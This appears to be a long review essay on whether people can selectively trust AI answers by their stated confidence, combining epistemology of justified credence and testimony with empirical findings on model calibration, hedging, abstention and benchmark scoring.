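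Pettigrew argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, once he has repaired them, count the same credences as justified. On both accounts, a credence is justified when it is close to the objective probability of the claim given the person's ground for it. He objects that neither account explains why anyone should want such a match. His own explanation is that the matching credence has the highest expected accuracy on any score that rewards honest probabilities.

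The formula applies to the reader's credence, which can differ from the confidence the source displays. Suppose a source labels a group of answers "95%", but only 24% of them are right. A reader who adopts the label as their credence is badly unjustified, but a reader who has learned how often answers with that label are right can be justified in a credence of 0.24.

### The source that always states its base rate

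The standard objection to these accounts is that a source can be calibrated but uninformative, as when it attaches "60%" to every answer and 60% of its answers are right. Goldman gave a version of this objection in later work. If 70% of the claims a person has an opinion about are true, she becomes perfectly calibrated by believing every one of them to degree 0.7, and he thought it wrong to call such a person perfectly reliable. Tang's example is a forecaster who knows that it rains on a fifth of days and announces a 20% chance every morning without ever looking at the weather data.

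Dunn replies that calibration has to hold in nearby possible cases as well as in actual ones. He imagines a professor who lies to every odd-numbered visitor each day and tells the truth to the rest. A student who has always happened to arrive in an even-numbered place has heard only the truth from him, but her way of forming beliefs is unreliable because she could easily have arrived one place earlier. Similarly, if it is an accident that 70% of a person's opinions are true, a uniform confidence of 0.7 in those opinions would soon stop matching the share that are true.

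In the remaining case, where the base rate is stable, Dunn accepts that the source is reliable but faults it for being uninformative. He compares it to someone who sees a tiger running towards her and believes only that there either is or isn't a tiger. Her belief is certain to be true, but it gives her no reason to run. In his medical example, one test gives every swollen finger a 70% chance of being broken, while another uses the patient's level of pain to divide the same patients into 50% and 90% groups. Both tests are calibrated, but a doctor should prefer the second because it discriminates better between broken and unbroken fingers. Dunn suggests measuring this as a separate virtue.

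Tang thinks the objection is harder to meet than this. If the forecaster has strong evidence of a storm and still announces 20%, her credence is unjustified, not merely uninformative. He requires the credence to fit the person's fuller evidence as well as the part she used. Pettigrew objects that Tang's formulation of this requirement treats some people in equally good positions differently. He prefers to separate two kinds of justification. The forecaster's 20% fits the ground she used, so she holds it justifiably in one sense, but her total evidence supports a higher figure.

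The always-60% source is less of a problem for selective trust than it appears. A reader who has only its labels is justified in having a credence of 0.6 in each answer, so the calibration accounts are right about her credences. If her threshold for full belief is above 0.6, she is not justified in believing any of the answers.

Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, returns to accuracy, the measure that Dunn rejected. He focuses mainly on the credences people have before they have any evidence. He scores a credence by its average accuracy across relevantly similar situations, and conjectures that it must reach the highest score the person can achieve on that topic. Applying this standard to the bird-watchers would answer Dunn's complaint. The cardinal observer's credence is as accurate as a red patch allows, whereas the timid blue jay observer could be more accurate by raising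 hers.

By the same standard, a reader of AI answers would be open to criticism if she gave every answer 60% credence when she could have used informative marks. But this standard makes justification depend on what a person is able to do, which Tang had already found to be a problem. Someone who cannot follow a simple deductive argument may use the best method available to him and still hold an unjustified credence.

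Beddor also objects that Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew all allow people to be fully justified while breaking the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a claim 80% one day and its denial 50% on another, and a reader adopts both numbers, which add up to more than 100%. Each number could still match how often the model is right at that level of confidence. Beddor shows that the most accurate set of credences is always consistent, so this reader's credences could be more accurate overall.

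### Does the hearer need reasons to trust the signal?

Theories of testimony ask what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker denies that hearers have a general right to believe what people tell them. She argues that a hearer needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is sincere and competent on this subject, and must watch for signs to the contrary. Fricker allows that hearers do much of this monitoring without thinking, as when they notice an evasive manner.

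Fricker's opponents think her view asks too much, since young children learn from adults long before they could have reasons for trusting them. Tyler Burge, in *Content Preservation* (1993), defends a default right to accept what someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson (2006) add that people who accept default trust can still require the hearer to monitor the speaker. On their view, the disagreement with Fricker is about whether the hearer also needs positive reasons for trust.

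Default trust is harder to defend for a language model than for a person. Burge's argument for such trust starts from the idea that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is a guide to truth. A language model's fluency is no sign that its answer is correct, so checking for the usual signs that a person is unreliable can also fail.

A defender of default trust could reply that the hearer monitors the confidence signal itself. Mara trusts the model unless the mark is missing, and if the marks are good, her monitoring works whether or not she has tested it. This is a fair reply, but it makes her justification fragile. Suppose she uses five chatbots and treats "certain" the same way in each, but only one uses the word meaningfully. If she happened to open that one today, she is in the same position as Dunn's student who happened to be an even-numbered visitor.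 To be reliable in nearby cases, she must be able to tell the good signal from the bad ones, which in practice requires evidence about this model's record. The two sides therefore demand much the same of an AI user, even though they disagree about trusting people.

### What a hedged answer entitles a hearer to believe

Hedges complicate this further, because most work on testimony concerns plain statements. In *Hedged Testimony*, Peter van Elswyk argues that a hedge weakens both the attitude a statement supports and the speaker's responsibility for its truth. "The library closes at six" gives the hearer some warrant to believe it and makes the speaker answerable if it is false. "I think the library closes at six" supports only a weaker attitude, such as leaning towards six, and leaves the speaker less to answer for. People who hedge merely to protect themselves therefore deprive their hearers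 of a stronger belief they could have had. A developer who trained a model to put "I think" before everything would do the same to its users.

Van Elswyk derives the warrant from social norms that make speakers responsible for what they tell others. It is unclear whether a language model is subject to such norms, since it loses nothing by being wrong. A reliabilist does not need these norms to justify belief. If a model's answers with "I think" have been right 80% of the time, a reader who knows this is justified in a credence of about 0.8 in such an answer, regardless of who is responsible for it.

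In *Hedged Assertion* (2020), Benton and van Elswyk ask whether hedging produces a weaker assertion or a different kind of speech act. The answer affects how to score a model. If "probably Lisbon" is a weak assertion of Lisbon, it is wrong when the answer is Porto. If it is a full assertion that Lisbon is probable, it can still be correct, and no single answer could refute it. Only a record of many such answers would show whether the model uses "probably" well.

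### Is a stated confidence testimony or a measurement?

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that judging verbalized confidence by calibration is a category error. Calibration suits signals that resemble measurements, such as the probabilities a model computes for its possible outputs. "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, and should be judged as a witness's would be, by whether her confidence drops when she meets counterevidence and fits the reasons she gives. For models that interpret images, the paper adds that the model's words should agree with the image.

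The paper illustrates this by testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 images. The model classified each image with added noise, with part of the picture hidden, after a verbal challenge, and under pressure that contained no new information. It gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the images were mildly degraded, its stated confidence stayed close to the maximum even as the evidence it cited became weaker. The paper concludes that average calibration would reveal the overconfidence but not the failure of confidence to change with the strength of the model's reasons. A test of 30 images can illustrate this failure but can't establish how common it is.

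Work on other models suggests that they share this failure. In *Not One Belief* (2026), verbalized confidence changed mostly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the changes followed the number of conversation turns rather than the evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which varied the evidence given to models and the credibility of its source, also reports that models may fail to incorporate evidence into their confidence.

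A strong reply is that calibration gives a tester the information she needs, provided that she measures it under the right conditions. If noise makes the model's answers less accurate but its stated confidence stays at 95%, the model is miscalibrated on noisy images, and the tester will find this by scoring those images separately. If accuracy also stays at 95%, the confidence was right not to change, and a witness who lowered it would be less trustworthy.

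*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty across 12 models on questions about medical images. Removing the correct option from multiple-choice questions made accuracy collapse but barely changed the uncertainty estimates. The testimony argument would describe this as the models missing a reason for doubt. But the experiment found the problem by comparing uncertainty with accuracy, and found it in uncertainty estimates in general, which the testimony argument would treat as measurements.

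Calibration and testimony are also compatible in ordinary life. Dunn describes a juror who will believe a witness only if the witness is justified, and a witness who is 60% confident that the attacker had brown hair. A reliabilist juror decides whether that 60% is justified by asking about its calibration, and the witness's statement is still testimony.

Two better points support the testimony view. First, a tester has to know which conditions to examine. Noise, missing options and misleading challenges are worth testing because they are reasons for doubt, and a list of accuracy figures does not suggest them. The second point concerns consistency. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a method can be well calibrated on average and still give a different confidence when someone slightly rewords the prompt. Beddor's result offers a way to explain this fault without appealing to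 testimony, since inconsistent credences are never as accurate as they could be, but ordinary calibration scores do not detect the fault.

Studies of what verbalized confidence represents only partly support either side. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that reported confidence tracks a model's commitment to its answer more closely than whether the answer is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), verbalized confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than confidence computed from output probabilities and then recalibrated. But it helped to predict when each of four models would abstain, even after controlling for the computed confidence. The two signals correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in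 Large Language Models*, similarly found that the internal directions encoding calibration and verbalized confidence are unrelated in three models.

A signal of commitment resembles a speaker's assertion more than a thermometer reading. This resemblance supports the testimony view's description but is not a reason to trust the signal. Firm commitment helps a reader judge whether an answer is true only to the extent that firmly committed answers are more often correct. The computed signals are not simple readings either. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, note that comparisons between token probabilities and verbalized confidence depend on methodological choices that researchers rarely state.

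### Eyewitnesses as a precedent

Psychologists have studied a human version of selective trust for decades. Eyewitnesses who pick a suspect from a police lineup are often wrong. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, John Wixted and Gary Wells (2017) concluded that a witness's confidence indicates more about accuracy than many researchers once thought. Under good procedures, when an adult witness identifies a suspect with high confidence at the first test, the identification is right roughly 95% of the time or more. Low-confidence identifications are much more error-prone.

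Highly confident eyewitness identifications are reliable only under strict conditions. The lineup must contain only one suspect, who must not stand out from the fillers, people the police know to be innocent. The officer must not know which person is the suspect and must warn the witness that the culprit may be absent. Someone must record the witness's confidence when the witness makes the choice. If the lineup is unfair, even highly confident identifications become much less accurate.

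Witnesses' confidence can also change after they make an identification. Wells and Amy Bradfield (1998) showed people a video of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him. Everyone picked someone, and if the experimenter congratulated them on identifying the suspect, they later remembered having been more certain of their choice. Brandon Garrett found the same problem in the trial records of 161 people who were misidentified by eyewitnesses and later cleared by DNA tests. In 57% of the cases, the witness had been unsure at first, but jurors typically heard a confident identification.

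This is a good precedent for a source being unreliable overall but reliable when confident. It also suggests that an AI user should ask a neutral question and give most weight to the confidence in the first reply, before any argument or encouragement. Evidence that one model's confidence changed with the number of turns supports this advice, though human and machine confidence may change for different reasons.

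Critics doubt how far the finding extends, even for people. *Convicting with Confidence?* (Shari Berkowitz and colleagues, 2022) warns against relying on it in real cases, where procedures often fall short of the ideal. The accuracy of confident identifications also depends on how often the police have the right suspect. Suppose witnesses confidently pick a guilty suspect in 40% of the lineups that include one, and an innocent suspect in 1% of the others. If half of all lineups contain the culprit, about 98% of the confident identifications are right. If only one in ten does, the figure falls to 82%, although the witnesses perform no worse.

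The comparison with AI also falls short because a lineup removes many errors before anyone has to decide whether to trust the witness. If she picks a filler, someone the police already know is innocent, they can tell at once that she is wrong, and the accuracy figure for identified suspects leaves out that mistake. A chatbot's user has no equivalent way to screen out errors, so every confident wrong answer looks to her as if it could be true.

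## How closely does the confidence that models express match their accuracy?

Language models' stated confidence usually gives some indication of whether they are right, but it tends to be too high, by an amount that depends on the model, the questions and the wording of the request. The best recent models have calibration errors of 7 to 9 points on one benchmark, while some smaller and older models have errors of more than 80 points on a test of obscure facts. The hedges that models add unprompted seem to indicate their accuracy less well than the percentages they give on request.

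### How testers obtain and score each signal

A tester asks the model for each answer and the probability, as a percentage, that it is correct. She then marks the answers against a key, which lets her measure both calibration and discrimination.

Models often hedge unprompted without giving a number, so human raters or a second language model rate each reply's wording on a scale from doubtful to certain. These ratings are enough to compare the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers and to compute an AUROC. Calibration error is harder to define, because the tester would first have to decide what percentage "I think" stands for.

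Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single letter. For a free-form answer, a developer can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but the result is the probability of one particular wording. If the same answer can be worded in many ways, each wording's probability can be low even when the model nearly always gives that answer.

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, avoids this problem by grouping repeated answers by meaning. In its simplest form,

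semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) × ln p(g)

where p(g) is the share of the answers that fall into group g. If seven of ten answers are Lisbon, two are Porto and one is Madrid, the entropy is 0.80. It is 0 when all ten agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. Its average AUROC of 0.79 comes from tests on Llama 2 and other open models of that period, in which a version that ignored meaning reached 0.69 and the probability a model gave to its own answer being true reached 0.70. An entropy of 0.80 is not a percentage, so a tester who wants to measure calibration can use the share of answers in the largest group instead, here 70% for Lisbon.

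### Early findings and what has changed

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the probabilities large models assigned to multiple-choice options were well calibrated when the questions were suitably formatted. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. Its stated confidence remained moderately calibrated when the type of problem changed.

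Preference training, which uses people's judgements of replies to adjust a model, seemed to make the model's confidence match its accuracy less closely. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) compared the model's answers to a set of multiple-choice questions before and after this training. The expected calibration error of its token probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked models with preference training to state their confidence as a percentage. These percentages were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the error. But the percentages that Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* were too high, lying mostly between 80% and 100% and often in multiples of five. Methods that used the models' internals did better, but in one comparison they raised the AUROC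 only from 0.522 to 0.605.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for both the early success of calibration and its later loss. They sampled repeated answers from base models, which have had only pretraining, and grouped them by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group closely matched how often that answer was right, although nobody had trained the models for this. They theorize that this calibration is a by-product of learning to predict text well, provided that the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. Reinforcement learning after pretraining and step-by-step reasoning each broke this match. This is good evidence that pretraining produces a usable confidence signal, but most people use models that have had further training and often reason before answering.

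Reasoning seems to have the opposite effect on the confidence percentages that models state. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared models trained to write out long reasoning with similar models without this training, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in every setup. This held even when the other models had a separate step to judge their confidence or had to list several candidate answers. Three of the reasoning models rarely considered their confidence until the researchers forced them to. The two findings are compatible because Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among repeated answers, not stated confidence. Long reasoning could make a model reach the same wrong answer more consistently while also revealing reasons for doubt that lower its stated confidence.

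### Percentages from recent models

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports some of the most favourable results. Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error of 0.069, GPT-5 at its standard setting 0.067 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.086. Earlier models from the same companies mostly had larger errors, such as 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models are not always better calibrated, however, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 0.344. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

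The Brier scores suggest that some of these models also discriminate well, meaning they state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103. If it had stated 76% for every answer, it would have scored 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182, so its percentages must have separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score but was right 83% of the time, and a constant 83% would have scored 0.143, so more of its good score came from accuracy and probably less from discrimination. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.250 it would have scored by always stating 50%.

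*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports calibration and discrimination separately, and both vary a lot across its three sets of results for stated confidence:

| Model | AUROC, first set | Calibration error | AUROC, second set | Calibration error | AUROC, third set | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.639 | 0.314 | 0.617 | 0.391 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.076 | 0.659 | 0.222 | 0.748 | 0.159 |
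| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 | 0.087 | 0.666 | 0.256 | 0.712 | 0.316 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.025 | 0.696 | 0.059 | 0.670 | 0.075 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stays fairly well calibrated throughout, but its AUROC falls from 0.851 to 0.670. In the third set, a reader could use its percentages to estimate fairly well how often it is right overall, but they would help much less in choosing which answers to believe. In the first set, stated confidence ranked the three newer models' answers better than agreement among ten samples did. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the AUROC was 0.809 for stated confidence and 0.734 for agreement. A user of such a model may therefore lose little by asking how confident it is instead of repeating the question.

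Selective trust depends mainly on how reliable a model's most confident answers are, which its average calibration error can overstate or understate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found overall calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, but errors of only 0.008 and 0.05 at the highest confidence level. The paper concludes that these two models are very likely right when they are nearly certain, and that accepting the other tested models' answers because they express high confidence would be unsafe. GPT-5.2's result is close to what selective trust needs, because its confidence is dependable at the top level even though it is mediocre overall. However, the tasks were proofs rather than factual questions, and a small error at the top level doesn't show how many answers reach it.

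GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, did much worse on a different task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on answering questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with confidence between 90 and 100, averaging 98.5, and 83% of them were right. In a second condition, which buried the evidence, 118 of its 123 answers fell in that range, and 81% of those were right. Rejecting the other five would have raised accuracy only from 79% to 81%. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. Because the tasks differ, these results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse calibrated than GPT-5.2, but they do show that a leading model released in 2026 can still give nearly all its answers very high confidence.

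### How much an unprompted hedge reveals

Most users never ask for a percentage, so they can judge a model's confidence only from the wording of its answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether that wording warns users that an answer may be wrong. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and three reasoning models (Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B). Each question had a complete version and one with the main subject removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Raters sorted the wording of each answer into three levels of certainty.

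Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge, so the absence of a hedge was little reassurance. The AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The published rates imply that the models hedged about 17% of the answers they gave. Rejecting those answers would have reduced a reader's error rate from about 44% to 40% and discarded about one in nine of the right answers.

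The incomplete questions should have prompted more doubt, because answering one requires guessing who or what it is about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of them. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

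Several choices in the study probably affected these figures. The three reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting and the two Gemma models had reasoning switched off, which may have removed the process that improves stated confidence in other studies. The models were also instructed to answer "accurately and concisely", and the request for brevity could have discouraged hedging. Some answers counted as unhedged contained words such as "likely", which many readers would take as hedges.

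The labels also had to be corrected because both raters had at first marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers later relabelled 247 replies with help from an AI system. The raters agreed only moderately when they first coded the hedges, so they reread the definitions and scored them again. Another 14 questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. Without those questions, the error rates fall to 34.1% for complete questions and 48.8% for incomplete ones. None of these problems seems large enough for its correction to raise the AUROC from 0.56 to a useful level. However, the study included no proprietary models, and its results may not carry over to models that reason at length.

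### Do hedges match a model's own uncertainty?

There are two possible reasons why a wrong answer lacks a hedge. The model may have no internal sign of the error, or it may have one that its wording does not reflect. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, looked for the second kind of failure in 16 models on 10 sets of questions. They split each reply into separate claims and had another model rate how decisively it worded each one, from 0 to 1. To estimate the first model's internal confidence in a claim, they generated 20 more replies and measured how many supported it. The score for a reply is

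faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

They then averaged this score evenly over levels of internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers counted as much as high-confidence ones. On this measure, a model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5.

Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Many always sounded certain, even when their repeated answers disagreed. Using the best of four simple prompts for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Decisiveness and internal confidence were only weakly correlated in most models, with correlations of 0.19 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the mismatch may come from the rating model, whose scores for longer texts correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings.

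A model might still use hedges consistently, even if its "perhaps" marks a different level of confidence than people would expect. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated a model's average internal confidence across the sentences in which it used that hedge. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge again.

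For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 within one set of questions and 0.26 across different sets. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12. The same hedge also tended to reflect lower confidence on question sets that were harder for the model, especially in the GPT-5 and Qwen3 models. A user who learned what "likely" meant in a model's answers about popular science could not assume it meant the same in answers about law.

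Most models kept their hedges in a similar order of confidence from one set of questions to another. Much of that consistency came from the difference between using a hedge and using none. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The drop matters less for a reader who trusts answers selectively by accepting unhedged ones and rejecting hedged ones, because that reader doesn't need to distinguish "likely" from "probably". However, the models were told to hedge when uncertain, an instruction ordinary users rarely give.

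In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar measure to each step of a model's written reasoning and found that reasoning training alone did not bring the model's wording closer to its internal confidence. This is consistent with the evidence that reasoning models state better confidence percentages, because a final percentage and the wording of the steps leading to it are different signals.

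Their results also show that estimates of a model's internal confidence depend on how it is measured. On a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered 11% correctly. Its average internal confidence in its reasoning steps was 0.82 when measured from its activations, 0.70 from agreement among samples and 0.61 from token probabilities. Many steps may be sound even when the final answer is wrong, so the model may be less overconfident than these figures suggest. But if a model is internally confident in a false claim, wording that faithfully reflects that confidence will mislead the reader.

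Models might also hedge poorly because they have a weak grasp of words for probability. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this by giving nine models lists of numerical risk estimates, such as for floods or cancer, and asking them to describe the likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Each model also chose one of seven phrases for how certain the estimate was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and its choices were close to the ranges experts had set for the same phrases. The other models scored 0.78 or less.

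A leading model such as GPT-5.4 can turn a given probability into the right word, so a poor vocabulary is unlikely to explain its misleading hedges about likelihood. It is much worse at expressing certainty, meaning how firm an estimate is. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on certainty, and no model scored above 0.40, though GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 with a different measure of spread. Firmness matters because "70%" could rest on thousands of cases or on a guess.

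### Does stated confidence lead to good decisions?

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which measures whether a model's percentages help a reader decide which answers to accept. It assumes a reader who accepts an answer only when the model's confidence reaches a threshold t. She earns 1 point for accepting a right answer, loses t / (1 − t) for accepting a wrong one and earns 0 for rejecting an answer. This is Chow's rule again, with the penalty written in terms of the threshold. The score averages her results over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally.

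If a model states confidence s, every reader whose threshold is s or lower accepts the answer. Adding up their gains and losses gives

score for a right answer = s

score for a wrong answer = s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer loses 0.19 points when the model states 50% confidence, 1.40 at 90% and 3.62 at 99%, and the loss grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 100%. Wu and colleagues prove that a model maximises its expected score under this scoring rule by stating the true probability that it is right.

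Of the three imaginary sources with 60% accuracy, A scores 0.31, B scores 0.23 and C scores −0.26. Correcting C's labels to 96% and 24% would raise its score to 0.43, the best of the three.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, none of them among today's leading systems. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, all 12 scored above zero, and the largest models had calibration errors of 2.6 to 11.1 points. On SimpleQA, which asks short questions about obscure facts, all 12 scored below zero, with calibration errors of 49.0 to 84.2 points. A score below zero means that someone who decided which answers to accept by the model's stated confidence would on average have done worse than someone who rejected every answer.

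More accurate models generally had better scores. On competition mathematics, however, GPT-4o solved 11.7% of the problems and scored −5.06, while Mistral's small model solved only 5.0% but scored better, at −1.68, because it was less sure of its errors. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) later applied the score to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Stated confidence and agreement among samples both scored far below zero because they gave failed attempts nearly maximum confidence.

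These scores depend heavily on the choice to weight all thresholds equally. A reader with a threshold of 75% loses 3 points from an error whether the model stated 90% or 99.9% confidence, but the Behavioral Alignment Score penalizes the error at 99.9% more than four times as heavily. A few errors stated near 100% confidence can therefore produce a very low score, even if they would harm most readers no more than other confident errors. Wu and colleagues allow other weightings, and a tester who knows how the model will be used should choose thresholds that suit that use.

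### Why the findings differ

Question difficulty accounts for much of the disagreement. In tests reported in *From Evidence to Belief*, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 91.5% on trivia and 92.4% on arithmetic word problems. It got 94% of the trivia questions right but only 24% of the arithmetic problems, so its calibration error was 0.037 on trivia and 0.684 on arithmetic. With an explanation added to each arithmetic problem, its accuracy rose to 97% and its calibration error fell to 0.033, although its average confidence changed by only 7 points. A model that nearly always states about 90% confidence will look well calibrated on any test where it is right about 90% of the time.

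Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o fit this pattern. Its calibration error was 3.5 points on the medical questions, where it was 91% accurate, and 70.5 points on SimpleQA, where it was 21% accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, was less confident on the harder questions. Its accuracy and calibration errors imply that its average confidence was at least 88% on the medical questions and at most 67% on SimpleQA, although it got only 18% of the SimpleQA questions right. SimpleQA may also exaggerate the problem, because its makers selected questions that GPT-4 had gotten wrong. Even a calibrated model will look overconfident on questions chosen because similar models fail them.

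The wording of the request matters too. Wu and colleagues compared asking for an answer and a percentage with asking for three candidate answers and a probability for each. On SimpleQA, the second request raised Llama 3.3's score from −2.97 to −0.25, perhaps because listing alternatives prompts a model to divide its confidence among them. The accuracy and ranking of the answers hardly changed. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that the point at which a model states its confidence also determines what information the percentage can draw on, so a figure given before the model reasons cannot reflect what the reasoning turns up.

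Standard measures also don't show how tightly a model's stated confidence clusters near 100%. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same calibration error, 68.1 and 68.8 points, and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama 3.3 had a lower Behavioral Alignment Score, −2.97 compared with −1.26, because it gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. Clustering also leaves a reader with few useful thresholds for deciding which answers to accept. If a model states 98% or 99% for nearly everything, she can accept almost all of its answers or almost none.

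Some studies report calibration but not discrimination, which can mislead, as Wu and colleagues' results show. When they statistically corrected the confidence percentages that five models gave on SimpleQA, the calibration errors fell from between 60 and 89 points to 6 or less, but the Behavioral Alignment Scores rose only to about zero. Llama 3.3, which was 19% accurate, scored 0.024, and it would have scored 0.020 by stating 19% for every answer. Its corrected percentages were well calibrated, but they were hardly more useful for choosing among its answers than a single figure for all of them.

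## Do models decline to answer when they do not know?

Some recent models decline enough of the questions they would get wrong that the answers they do give are nearly always correct, while others attempt almost every question. On a test of obscure facts revised in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon answers about half the questions and gets about 96% of those right, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro answers nearly all of them and gets about 47% right. When a model abstains reliably, users don't have to ask for a percentage or interpret a hedge. However, they no longer choose the confidence threshold, and they cannot see how many right answers the model withheld.

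### Why most tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models still guess after later training. A blind guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining has none. They prove that under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about which answers are right.

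Two imaginary models illustrate the problem. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never states a falsehood. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. B gets the higher score, although A is far more useful to someone who trusts answers selectively.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each reply from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an abstention may still score below a fair answer that contains errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect new hallucination tests to help little as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still raises a model's expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

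The proof shows what a model would do if it were optimized only for a high score. It is less clear how much of real models' guessing comes from this incentive. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues concede that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. The 2025 paper contains a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment that changes the scoring and compares the resulting models. Benchmarks are also only one influence on training. Human raters may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, and changing the benchmarks would not change that preference.

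The proposed remedy is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. This is Chow's rule again. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, though the paper prints 2.

Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold in each question. If testers keep the penalty secret, a model that guesses freely scores best when the penalty is low, and one that abstains readily scores best when it is high, so developers have no agreed target. If testers state it, a single model can adapt to each threshold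 and score best at all of them. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Testers can check for it by varying the threshold and measuring the error rate, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

### Abstention on SimpleQA

OpenAI's summary compares two of the company's own models on SimpleQA. The counts are per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Reliability when answering |
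|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 / 48 = 46% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 / 99 = 24% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first. Yet gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers and only 2 fewer right ones, and when it answered, it was almost twice as likely to be correct. The small difference in right answers suggests that it lost few right answers by declining, but the two are different models, and these figures don't show how many of the 52 declined questions gpt-5-thinking-mini would have gotten right.

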